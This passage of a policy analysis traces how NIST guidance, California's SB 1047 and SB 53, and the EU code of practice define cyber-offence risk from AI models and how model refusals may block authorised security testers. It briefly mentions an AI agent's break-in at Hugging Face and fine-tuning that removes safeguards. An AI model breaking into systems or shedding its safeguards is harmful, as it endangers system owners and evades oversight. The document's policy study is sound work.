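More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Several organisations published what they had sent, and none of those described here represents working testers:

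| Commenter on the first draft | Kind of organisation | A point it made |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Data Innovation | Think tank | NIST should add a way to report misuse after a model's release |
| SIIA | Software trade association | NIST should label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance is lacking |
| MIRI | AI safety institute | Accidents and misaligned AI will need guidance of their own |

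The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), a digital rights group, commented on both drafts, the first time with the research institute Data & Society. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation that works on security, responded to the second draft in *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025). The other commenters may include practitioners, but the clearest objection from the researchers' side came from disclose.io in August 2026, seventeen months after the comment period closed.

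It is difficult to credit security practitioners with the changes between NIST's drafts. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations, while NIST thanks commenters collectively in its summary. Some of the changes suit researchers. The second draft puts more weight on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools. Under that approach, a model that only matches a free scanner adds little risk. NIST also extended its advice on reporting problems to the public, where it had covered only employees and contractors. It now suggests that developers work with cybersecurity professionals to fix bugs before a wide release.

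Work on the draft, which also rested on an act of Congress, continued after the executive order was revoked, and NIST accepted comments until 15 March 2025. As of late August 2026, NIST had not issued a final version, and disclose.io found no open comment period. disclose.io plans to comment on the cyber appendix if NIST publishes another draft.

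## California's SB 1047, 2024

On 7 February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models by law to take precautions against disasters, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Wiener and legislative committees revised the definition of which cyberattacks the bill covered several times before the legislature passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Companies, investors and open-source groups fought over the bill, but hardly any professional security testers took part in the debate.

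### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The first version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), used a capability trigger. A model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to enable one of several listed harms "in a way that would be significantly more difficult" without such a model. The listed cyber harm was at least $500 million of damage through attacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state.

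Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have such a capability or come close to one. It had to allow for people removing the model's safeguards and for *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on new data. The definition included abilities that appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate them. A model that refused to write exploits could therefore still count as hazardous if an expert could retrain it to write them, much as under the federal executive order of 2023.

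A model that is good at finding flaws in the controllers that operate switches in electricity substations could help a utility repair them or help an attacker cause a blackout costing $500 million. The early text did not take the utility's use into account. If the developer could not rule out the attacker's use, it had to take precautions. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, summarises these precautions, which included reasonable safeguards to stop individuals from using the capability to cause such harm and a ban on release if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill left the choice of safeguards to the developer, which might have satisfied the duty by verifying that the utility was genuine or by blocking everyone's questions about substations.

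The Senate amended the bill five times between 20 March and 16 May but changed little in the cyber clause. The Assembly's first amended version, dated 5 June (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), still used "hazardous capability" and still counted abilities that experts could bring out by fine-tuning. The large change came on 18 June, when Wiener accepted a rewrite by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), includes the new wording. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the next version 20 June and lists further amendments on 3 July, 19 August and 22 August.

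| | As introduced, 7 February | Committee rewrite, June | Final text, passed 28–29 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm | Critical harm |
| Cyber clause | At least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Adds mass casualties | Adds that the model must conduct the attack or give "precise instructions" for it |
| Ability that appears only after expert fine-tuning | Counts as a hazardous capability | Clause deleted | Not in the definition, but testing must cover later modifications |
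| Help that does not count | Help without which the harm would be about as easy | Publicly accessible information | Information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and help that was not material |
| What the developer must achieve | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |

The change from "hazardous capability" to "critical harm" replaced a capability trigger with a harm trigger in the bill's definitions, but it made less difference in practice. The old text had defined critical harm by reference to hazardous capability, and hazardous capability by listing harms, and the committee wanted to remove the duplication. It said the new wording still concerned a model's capability to cause or enable those harms. The final text required a developer to assess, before release, whether its model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially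 enabling a critical harm", even if no harm had occurred. The developer also had to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications of the model, which still included the removal of safeguards.

The words "precise instructions" narrowed SB 1047's cyber clause. Earlier versions covered any sufficiently large attack that a model had enabled. The final version covered damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure only if it was caused "by a model conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," the attack. It would have covered a model that listed the commands for shutting down a particular grid, but probably not one that explained in general terms how substation controllers fail. This wording protects teaching and general research. It does less for testers, because they need proofs of concept that work against a particular system, and those are about as precise as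 instructions get. A year later, SB 53 left instructions out of its cyber clause.

### The phishing example

The Electronic Frontier Foundation took a position of "support if amended" in EFF's *S.B. 1047* (2024), a letter of 26 March from Hayley Tsukayama to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. EFF wanted a drastic amendment that would focus the bill on CalCompute, a public computing cluster the bill proposed to create, and it had little praise for the other provisions. At the Assembly hearing in June, EFF's representative spoke in the queue of opponents, and the chair remarked that this had confused her.

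Much of the letter concerns definitions. The bill's list of disasters also included other threats "of comparable severity", and Tsukayama asked who would decide what was comparable, and by what measure. She also objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety determinations turned out to be wrong. The penalty was for perjury, which normally requires a statement the speaker knows to be false, so an honest mistake should not have been a crime. But a company's chief technology officer might still have worried about being prosecuted for one.

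As an example, EFF cited *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In small tests, they had found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person from public information. An attacker might ask a model for a short email that mentions an urgent project deadline and asks an engineer at a power company to open a link. An honest project manager might send the same email. The attacker's version is dangerous because of the page behind the link, which might copy the engineer's password and which the model never sees. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails, which would also stop people using it for ordinary marketing.

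This works well against an attacker who doesn't reveal their purpose. It works less well against one who asks for a message that will trick someone, or who uses one account to generate ten thousand personalized messages to strangers. A marketing firm might also send personalized messages on that scale.

Unlike a phishing email, exploit code often contains the dangerous part in its text. For example, an exploit may bypass the randomization of a server's memory layout and make the server run an attacker's instructions. Few ordinary programs do anything similar, so a request for one is good evidence of what the code is for. A developer can have its model refuse such requests without refusing to write software in general, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about email doesn't apply to this kind of code.

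A narrower version of their argument does apply to exploits. The model cannot detect whether the server's owner agreed to the test, just as it cannot detect what is on the page behind the link. A developer that blocks the exploit therefore blocks testers as well as intruders, though not an accountant who wants help with a spreadsheet. Refusals burden a much smaller group than in the email case, but that group includes the people who repair servers.

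The hospital tester's dozen lines of code are closer to the email, since the programmer who built the portal would have written something very similar. A model that refused to write any such code would be useless for web development. So the argument is strong for simple web flaws and weaker for exploits against hardened software, which are more likely to be used in an attack that does $500 million of damage.

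The example is therefore better evidence against crude filters than against SB 1047. Under the text EFF was criticising, a model's help counted only if the harm would have been significantly more difficult to cause without it. A single deceptive email would probably have failed that test, because a person can write one by hand, but ten thousand tailored emails might have passed.

Tsukayama did not extend the example to exploits, and her letter does not mention penetration tests or vulnerability research, although EFF had defended researchers for years. One of her smaller complaints was about a phrase that would have helped them. The bill defined a safety incident partly as a model engaging in unsafe behaviour "other than at the request of a user", and she wondered why requested behaviour should be left out. A tester who tells a model to attack a laboratory server is making such a request,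 so the developer would have had nothing to report under that part of the definition. The final text kept the exclusion but dropped the phrase "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", which she had also criticised as undefined.

### What the other opponents wanted

The loudest opponents were companies and investors. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024). Meta warned that it would deter innovation. Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, and more than 130 startup founders argued in a signed letter that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, also campaigned against the bill. These objections overlap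 with the security researchers' complaint about vague definitions, but the companies, founders and investors were worried about their own costs and liability.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August. All three publish open software or open models, and they supported CalCompute. They objected to the term "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined only as not meaning full or practical certainty. They also compared a developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is somewhat persuasive about developers' limited control over users, but it is weak for cyberattacks, because anybody can write a ransom note without a word processor, and very few people can write a working exploit for a power grid without help.

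The letter's arguments are about open models, definitions and liability. The three organisations treated security as a general benefit of openness, since outsiders can examine and test an open model. They did not argue that defenders need open models to investigate attacks, although Hugging Face's own staff would need one for this two years later.

Others worried about research, and by research they mostly meant research on AI:

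- The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a statement that the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. It argued that this would harm work on interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its answers) and on AI safety.
- Academic AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, joined by postdoctoral researchers and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California, predicted a chilling effect on open releases, as CalChamber (2024) reported. CalChamber is the state's chamber of commerce and was itself a leading opponent.
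- The AI Alliance wrote that the bill would "thwart advancements in safety and security", in a passage that another opponent, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The passage does not give an example of such an advance.
- An *Open Letter* asking for a veto drew 228 signatories, beginning with the Berkeley computer scientists Ion Stoica, Joseph E. Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. It argued that the bill would stifle open-source development and discourage small businesses.

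Open models matter to security work, and the bill could have affected their supply. A four-person security firm, for example, might download an open-weight model and fine-tune it to write exploits for its clients' systems. SB 1047 would not have made the firm a developer, because the fine-tuning would have used far too little computing power. The company that released the original model would have remained largely responsible for what the modified version could do. That company might then have decided not to release its next model, and the firm would have had to use a commercial model with filters.

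The Assembly committee acknowledged that the original developer was in a difficult position. Under the bill, whoever fine-tuned a model became its new developer only after using 3 × 10^25 computing operations, nearly a third of what it took to train a covered model. To show how little retraining it takes to change a model, the committee compared two figures. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning began to alter a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is roughly one 65-millionth of that amount. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against everything that people might do below the threshold. The bill gave a state body power to revise the threshold from 2027, too late to help a company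 deciding in 2025 whether to publish a model.

In August the drafters added a minimum cost of $10 million to the fine-tuning rules. Read literally, a fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Cheap retraining that strips out a model's safeguards would have fallen outside that part of the definition. This was probably a drafting error, since the bill also required developers to test for such modifications.

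### The missing practitioners

The Assembly committee's analysis lists the organisations that had registered a position by 18 June. Thirty-nine supported the bill, two supported it if amended, nineteen opposed it and two opposed it unless amended. The supporters were mainly AI safety groups, startups and a few labour and civic organisations. The opponents were almost all trade associations, and none represented penetration testers or vulnerability researchers. The list does not include disclose.io, HackerOne or the Hacking Policy Council.

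Nobody introduced themselves as a security practitioner at the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on SB 1047, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The opponents who spoke were lobbyists, the head of a weather-forecasting company and a machine-learning engineer who had helped to place nurses during the pandemic. The supporters' witnesses were a 19-year-old campaigner and a startup founder. Wiener also brought Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to answer technical questions. Painter's work is the closest to security testing of anyone's there, but METR studies what models can do and does not look for flaws in systems such as hospital websites. The famous experts in the wider debate, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both supported the bill, are AI scientists.

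The reason for this absence is unclear. The export rule proposed in 2015 would have required researchers themselves to get licences, and they responded in large numbers. SB 1047 put its duties on companies that spent over $100 million on training a model, and at the start of 2024 few testers depended on such models. Some of the bill's security provisions would also have created work for the profession, since developers had to protect their models from theft by well-resourced attackers. People with an interest in security discussed that part of the bill. In the comments on a forum post, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, readers argued over whether security firms could insure customers against break-ins, and one thought they would make terrible insurers because all their customers might be hit at once.

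The Senate analysis reports only one request about the cyber clause, and it would have widened the clause. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, supported the bill but asked Wiener to delete the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks, which he kept. The institute argued that a developer could hardly estimate damage that precisely in preliminary tests, and that a model able to help attack critical infrastructure needed assessment and safeguards in any case. The point about measurement is fair, because a test can show that a model breaks into a simulated water plant but not what the resulting flood would cost. But without the threshold, a model would have counted as hazardous for helping with an attack on one small pumping station, and that ability is very close to what a utility's own testers need.

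### What the replies answered

Supporters mostly responded to objections that critics had raised. When critics said the bill would burden small companies, Wiener replied that it applied only to models costing at least $100 million to train, and that no such model was known to exist. When they said developers could not prevent every misuse, he told the Assembly committee that developers had to look for "not a remote or theoretical risk, but a concrete risk" of catastrophe and reduce it, but did not have to eliminate it. He said large companies had already promised to carry out such evaluations, but their management and the pressure for profit might change. When a committee member asked what harm there would be in waiting, he pointed to data privacy and social media, where the damage had occurred while legislators waited.

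Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* urged the governor to judge the bill by its text. It stressed that the bill required developers to use reasonable care in writing and following a safety protocol, and that the harms it covered were mass casualties and damage above $500 million. This is a good answer to the claim that the bill would punish a developer for any crime committed with its model, but it does not settle whether a developer taking reasonable care would have refused to help a tester.

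The committees conceded some points. CalChamber had complained that a developer had to judge a model's abilities before training it, when it did not yet have any. The Senate analysis replied that a developer only had to determine whether it could rule out hazardous abilities, and could go ahead with precautions if it could not. Two months later the Assembly committee agreed that asking for the judgement before training was confusing, and deleted the procedure. The criticism was sound for a cyber trigger because writing exploits is a single task. Developers can predict from computing power that a larger model will be better in general, but Wiener himself acknowledged to the Senate committee that performance on any single task is less predictable.

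The Senate committee also found the duty to follow "covered guidance" arguably too vague, and the Assembly committee removed it. Open-source developers had feared having to build a switch into published models that could turn off every copy. The Assembly committee limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled.

### The amendments and the line between attack and defence

Three of the changes bear on defenders, though Wiener and the committees made them for other reasons.

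**Public information.** The original bill excluded any harm that would have been about as easy to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee thought this too generous. Under that exclusion, it noted, the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree could argue that the killer could just as easily have used a knife. The new exclusion applied only to information, and the final version covered information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. A developer would not have been responsible for the result if its model explained a published flaw and the published proof of concept. The exclusion would not have covered a newly discovered flaw that nobody had published. It is unclear whether "accessible" includes material that an ordinary person can download but probably cannot use, such as a conference paper on memory exploits.

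The new exclusion was in one respect narrower for security tools than the one it replaced. The first definition did not cover a model that could do no more than a free scanner, whether the model explained how to scan or ran the scan itself. The new exclusion applied only to information, so it would not have covered an agent that runs scans.

The final text partly made up for this. A harm counted only if the model had caused or "materially enabled" it, and if the model worked in combination with other software, the model had to have contributed materially to what that software could do. If an attacker broke into a grid with an ordinary exploit kit, the model's developer would not have been responsible if the model had only tidied up the attacker's notes, but might have been if it had written the exploit. Developers would therefore have had less reason to restrict the routine help testers often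 get from models, such as summarising scan results or drafting reports. They would still have had reason to restrict exploit writing, including for testers.

Mozilla and its co-signatories were still objecting to "reasonable assurance" on 8 August, so "reasonable care" must have replaced it in one of the two sets of amendments later that month. Negligence law uses this standard, and a court applying it can weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents. A developer could have argued that blocking all exploit requests was an unreasonable precaution because it left hospitals and utilities less well defended.

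The bill would not have made that argument easy. It listed four considerations for a court, all about the quality of the developer's precautions and none about the burden on other people. One was whether the developer's safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similar models. If three companies refused exploit requests and a fourth helped testers, the fourth would have had to explain why its looser practice wasn't inferior. A judge could have considered factors outside the list. But the possible penalty for a first violation that did harm or posed an imminent threat was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered. For later violations it was 30 per cent. A company's lawyers would probably have advised it to do what its competitors did.

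All three amendments distinguished between kinds of help by how much they added, or between precautions by how careful they were. None mentioned whether a system's owner had consented to a test or what the test was for. The final text did not define "cyberattack", and it kept the open-ended category of comparably severe harms that EFF had criticised in March. It reserved one seat on a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, while the five-member board in the June text had no security seat. The board would have approved regulations on which models the law covered, but it would have had no say over whom a developer had to serve.

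In the drafters' defence, nobody had asked them for more, and no one warned in the committees' analyses or at the June hearing that companies might overreact to the law and restrict ordinary testing.

### The veto

The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August, by 48 votes to 16 according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, and the Senate agreed to it the next day. The legislative record, CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), shows that the governor vetoed the bill and returned it to the Senate on 29 September.

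According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risk of how people used them. It would have exempted a small model used in a dangerous setting and imposed strict rules on a large one doing harmless work. He also preferred federal regulation. His first point has some merit for cyberattacks, since a small model trained on exploit code could be more useful to an intruder than a large general one.

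Defenders might not have done better under the kind of law he described. A rule based on where people use a model would apply most strictly to hospitals, power stations and water plants, where security testers are also most needed. Unless the rule also depended on who had authorised the work, a hospital's tester would count as using a powerful model in a high-risk setting, and the developer would have a new reason to refuse her.

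After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts, to propose a framework for the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts this history in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of Wiener's follow-up bill.

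## The European Union's code of practice, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but doesn't specify how. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in which thirteen independent experts set out one way to comply. The code's safety chapter is for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The experts assumed that the chapter would cover 5 to 15 companies. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, estimated that about 33 models were already above the act's threshold.

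Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the act either way. Signing makes it easier to show that they do. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence to the code as a sign of compliance with the act. However, the preamble to the experts' earlier *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that adherence was not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI and Mistral AI had signed by mid-July 2025, according to Soder and Prović. CSET also listed Google and Anthropic as supporters, while Meta had announced that it would not sign.

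### How the description of cyber offence changed

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to Akin's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Two more drafts followed before the final text. All four versions list "cyber offence" among the systemic risks that every signatory must assess, but their descriptions of it differ.

| Version | Attacks covered | Abilities named | Wording that matters to defenders |
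|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Any | Finding or exploiting vulnerabilities | Many dangerous capabilities also have beneficial uses |
| Second draft | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, attack scaling | Adds that a model with such capabilities does not necessarily pose a systemic risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | As in the second draft | Adds "operational use" | Defines cyberattacks as "unauthorised"; keeps the point about beneficial uses only as material for a possible recital |
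| Final text, July 2025 | As in the second draft | The same four, as examples | Refers to lower barriers for "malicious actors"; drops the definition and the point about beneficial uses |

Read literally, the first draft of the code treated the ability to find a flaw in a patient portal as a systemic risk. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) corrected this by limiting the cyber offence entry to large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and explained that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". It also added a note to protect legitimate scientific research to the entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not to the cyber offence entry directly above it, although security research needs the same protection.

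The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came closest to separating testers from intruders. Its glossary defined a cyberattack as an unauthorised action that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system's contents. This definition would have excluded the hospital's tester, because the hospital had agreed to her test, but would probably have covered the patient who checks the portal flaw on a relative's account, since the relative can't give permission for the hospital.

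The third draft was also stricter about automated vulnerability discovery, which the second draft had given as an example of cyber offence. The third draft dropped the words "for example", and its glossary defined a list after the word "including" as the minimum a signatory had to cover, so a company could no longer treat automated discovery as an optional part of the category.

The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, again lists the abilities as examples. A signatory must now consider whether a model significantly lowers "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increases the impact they can achieve. The earlier drafts used the phrase about barriers only for weapons. Applying it to cyberattacks helps defenders a little, because a company can argue that a model adds little risk if it only speeds up work that skilled attackers could already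 do. But faster attacks may also do more damage, and a filter designed to stop beginners from attacking also blocks beginners who are defending systems, such as a small clinic's only IT employee.

The final glossary does not define a cyberattack, so the cyber clause no longer depends on whether a system's owner gave permission. Connecticut wrote that permission test into its own law in 2026. The European text is still triggered by capability, and signatories must define measurable levels of cyber offence risk in terms of what their models can do.

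### What commenters wanted

The experts received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. For the third draft, they sent a survey inviting written feedback to members of the code's working groups and observers of its plenary. An independent researcher who had not joined the process by then had no obvious way to comment.

HackerOne contributed to the code and welcomed the result. In *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, Booth and Woolslayer write that the company had pressed for red-teaming, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties, and that the final text reflects many of its recommendations. The code asks signatories to run bug bounties on their public-facing systems and to attack their own networks often, mainly to prevent theft of a model's files. It also suggests bug bounties and red-teaming as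 ways to study the models themselves. HackerOne sells all of these services, and its post ends by inviting AI companies to get in touch. The code will create more work for testers, but the post doesn't discuss whether AI models will help them do it.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) objected that the first draft's list of risks followed the priorities of a few large developers and overlooked more likely harms, such as the failure of AI-written code in critical systems. It considered cyber offence better grounded than most of the listed risks, but doubted that anyone could measure the risk from the model alone, without knowing where people would use it. The hospital's case supports this doubt, because the danger of a working exploit also depends on whether the hospital has patched its portal.

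Among other suggestions, Hugging Face proposed research into benchmarks that measure a model's performance on legitimate tasks and on abuse together, which would have helped defenders directly by letting developers see the trade-off. With such a benchmark, a company might learn that a new filter stopped 90 of 100 attacks but also blocked 60 of 100 legitimate tests, and look for a better filter. The final code requires companies to test whether their safeguards work and whether attackers can get around them, but not to count the legitimate users they block.

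CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, made a more basic objection to the first draft. It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the cyber risk from existing technology, and wanted the experts to prioritise documented harms such as discrimination. That judgement about the models of 2024 is now outdated, as an AI agent's break-in at Hugging Face showed in July 2026.

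CDT Europe also made an argument similar to the one security researchers now make. It warned that broad definitions of risk could lead companies to restrict free expression and the pursuit of knowledge, because the analysis behind a vaccine can resemble the analysis behind a biological weapon. A proof of concept can likewise resemble an intruder's exploit, but CDT Europe did not extend the point to vulnerability research. It recommended that companies rely where possible on users' behaviour instead of the content of their requests. This would not have helped security testers much, because they often behave like attackers.

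None of these three responses argues that the cyber category would discourage vulnerability research. They are a small sample of several hundred, so a European security firm, the Hacking Policy Council or an individual researcher may have raised the problem elsewhere. HackerOne's approval is weak evidence that the security field as a whole saw the code as helpful, since few security businesses have as much to gain from bug bounties.

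### Why the debate differed from California's

Opponents of California's SB 1047 could hope to stop the bill, which the governor eventually vetoed. The European commenters were discussing how companies should comply with an act that was already law. Defeating the code would have left the act's duties in place and given companies less guidance on how to meet them, so it made more sense to ask for specific additions, as HackerOne did.

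Security companies also had more to like in the code than in SB 1047, because they could read it as an endorsement of their profession's methods. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models from theft, while the code names bug bounties and channels for reporting flaws, and commits signatories not to retaliate against certain outside testers.

These explanations fit the published responses, but they are inferences. They also leave out that neither of the two texts under debate put a duty on testers themselves, unlike the American export proposal of 2015.

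### What the final text allows for defence

The code does not require companies to refuse requests for exploits. Signatories must adopt "appropriate" safety mitigations, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for reducing systemic risk. A company could argue that filtering requests to exploit simple web flaws is unnecessary, because a flaw that leaks one record at a time from a patient portal has little to do with a large-scale, sophisticated attack.

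One of the code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, supports that argument. It encourages methods that address a risk "while maintaining beneficial capabilities", and states that these take more technical effort than less precise methods. Its example is biomedical research, but the same reasoning applies equally well to security. For instance, a company might let its model explain and reproduce published flaws while restricting its help with attacks on power station controllers.

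Another recital, however, directs signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. When it is unclear whether a safeguard should cover a certain kind of request, this favours covering it. The code calls for mitigation in proportion to the risk, but it doesn't direct companies to weigh the burden on people who use a model for legitimate work.

The code's list of possible safeguards includes refusals, filters, and limiting access to "vetted users" at first, though it gives no criteria for vetting them. The list also includes "offering tools for other actors to use" against the risks a model creates, so helping defenders could count as compliance. For example, a developer that gave hospitals a scanner, built on its own model, to find and repair flaws before intruders reached them could report the scanner as a mitigation. The code doesn't suggest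 this use itself.

The code also exempts a company from the chapter's rules on protecting a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. There is little point in guarding a model's files when thieves can get something better for free. Researchers could borrow this reasoning to support their similar argument about refusals and open-weight models. The code doesn't extend the exemption to refusals, and one reason to be cautious about doing so is that running a large open-weight model takes more money and skill than opening an account with a commercial provider.

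### Protection for people who test the model

The code is much more specific about outsiders who test AI models. Before releasing a model, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators examine it, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. For evaluation teams, the code accepts three years' work in a relevant field as an alternative to a doctorate.

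After release, unless the same exception for safe models applies, the company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version. It must also give them access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need that version to assess cyber risk, because testing a model that refuses to write exploits reveals little about how well it could write them. The company publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators and may set stricter ones for the version with the fewest safeguards.

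The European Commission's text then forbids signatories to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. The evaluators must meet five conditions:

- They do not deliberately disrupt the service, unless the company has expressly permitted it.
- They do not deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law allows.
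- They do not deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security.
- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the company's disclosure procedure, which may hold up publication for no more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

The third draft went somewhat further than the final version. It called for signatories to contribute to a "legal and technical safe harbour regime" and to give free credits to people doing non-commercial research on systemic risks. It allowed a delay of 30 days instead of 30 business days and did not include the public safety condition. The final version keeps most of the protection but drops the term "safe harbour".

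The promise covers evaluators the company has chosen. Signatories must also provide a secure channel for outsiders to report security problems, so someone who gets past a model's safeguards from an ordinary account can report it, but the ban on retaliation doesn't clearly apply to that person. The American proposals to protect people who test AI also concern testing the model.

Suppose a signatory company appoints the hospital's tester to evaluate its model. If she gets the model to write malicious code and reports this to the company, it may not sue her or close her account for it. If she then uses the ordinary version of the model to test the hospital's portal, with the hospital's written permission, the company may refuse to help or suspend her account for asking. The code would give her no grounds for complaint because testing the portal isn't an evaluation of the model, even though it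 protects patients more directly.

The same gap affects her confidentiality. When outside evaluators test a model before release, a signatory may not store or analyse what they type unless they expressly permit it. The code doesn't give ordinary users like her this protection. Signatories must also try to trace the causes of any serious incident, including the inputs that led to it, and the code advises them to start keeping relevant records before one occurs. Her requests might describe a flaw that the hospital hasn't repaired yet, so a log of them would be valuable to an attacker.

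### Enforcement from August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, did not allow the Commission to fine companies until 2 August 2026. Soder and Prović describe fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, the removal of a model from the market. The Commission's AI Office can also demand information and interview companies.

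These powers give companies a reason to be strict, because a company may be fined for doing too little about cyber risk, but the code does not penalise it for turning away a legitimate tester. The AI Office could still notice an excessive refusal policy, because signatories must send it a report on each model that specifies how they intend the model to behave, for example by listing topics it should refuse. Whether the office would object depends partly on how many staff it has. The experts who led work on the safety chapter recommended that its AI safety unit grow to 100 people. A smaller unit would probably look for dangerous gaps in a company's filters before it looked for unnecessary restrictions.

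The code requires companies to report incidents sooner than California's SB 53 does, and for less damage. If a model's involvement leads to a "serious cybersecurity breach", the signatory must report it within five days of learning of the model's role. The deadline is two days if the result is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither duty depends on deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so if an AI agent broke into a supplier's network and cost the supplier $3 million, the signatory would probably have to report it, though SB 53 would not require a report. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to fit the code's description too. An authorised penetration test would not count, because it isn't a breach.

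The code does not require signatories to explain in their safety frameworks how they treat security research. It calls for risk levels based on capability, and OpenAI's framework already has one, "High", which can cover a good deal of ordinary testing. Soder and Prović note that the code mirrors policies that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already drawn up, so that threshold did not originate with the code. But the code makes such a threshold harder to abandon, because signatories must justify their risk levels and record every change to their frameworks.

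Researchers may not be able to see those justifications. The AI Office receives the full framework, but a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on public scrutiny. A tester whose requests a model keeps refusing might therefore never learn whether the company was following a commitment to the regulator or its own policy.

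## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, 2025 and 2026

California and New York both enacted frontier AI laws in 2025, and the two laws have had identically worded cyber triggers since March 2026. Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September. It covers a frontier model that carries out a cyberattack, or one of a few serious crimes, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The model must also pose a foreseeable risk of contributing materially, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. Both states began with different wording. In California, trade associations asked for most of the changes, and security practitioners hardly appear in the record.

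### How "assist" dropped out of the California bill

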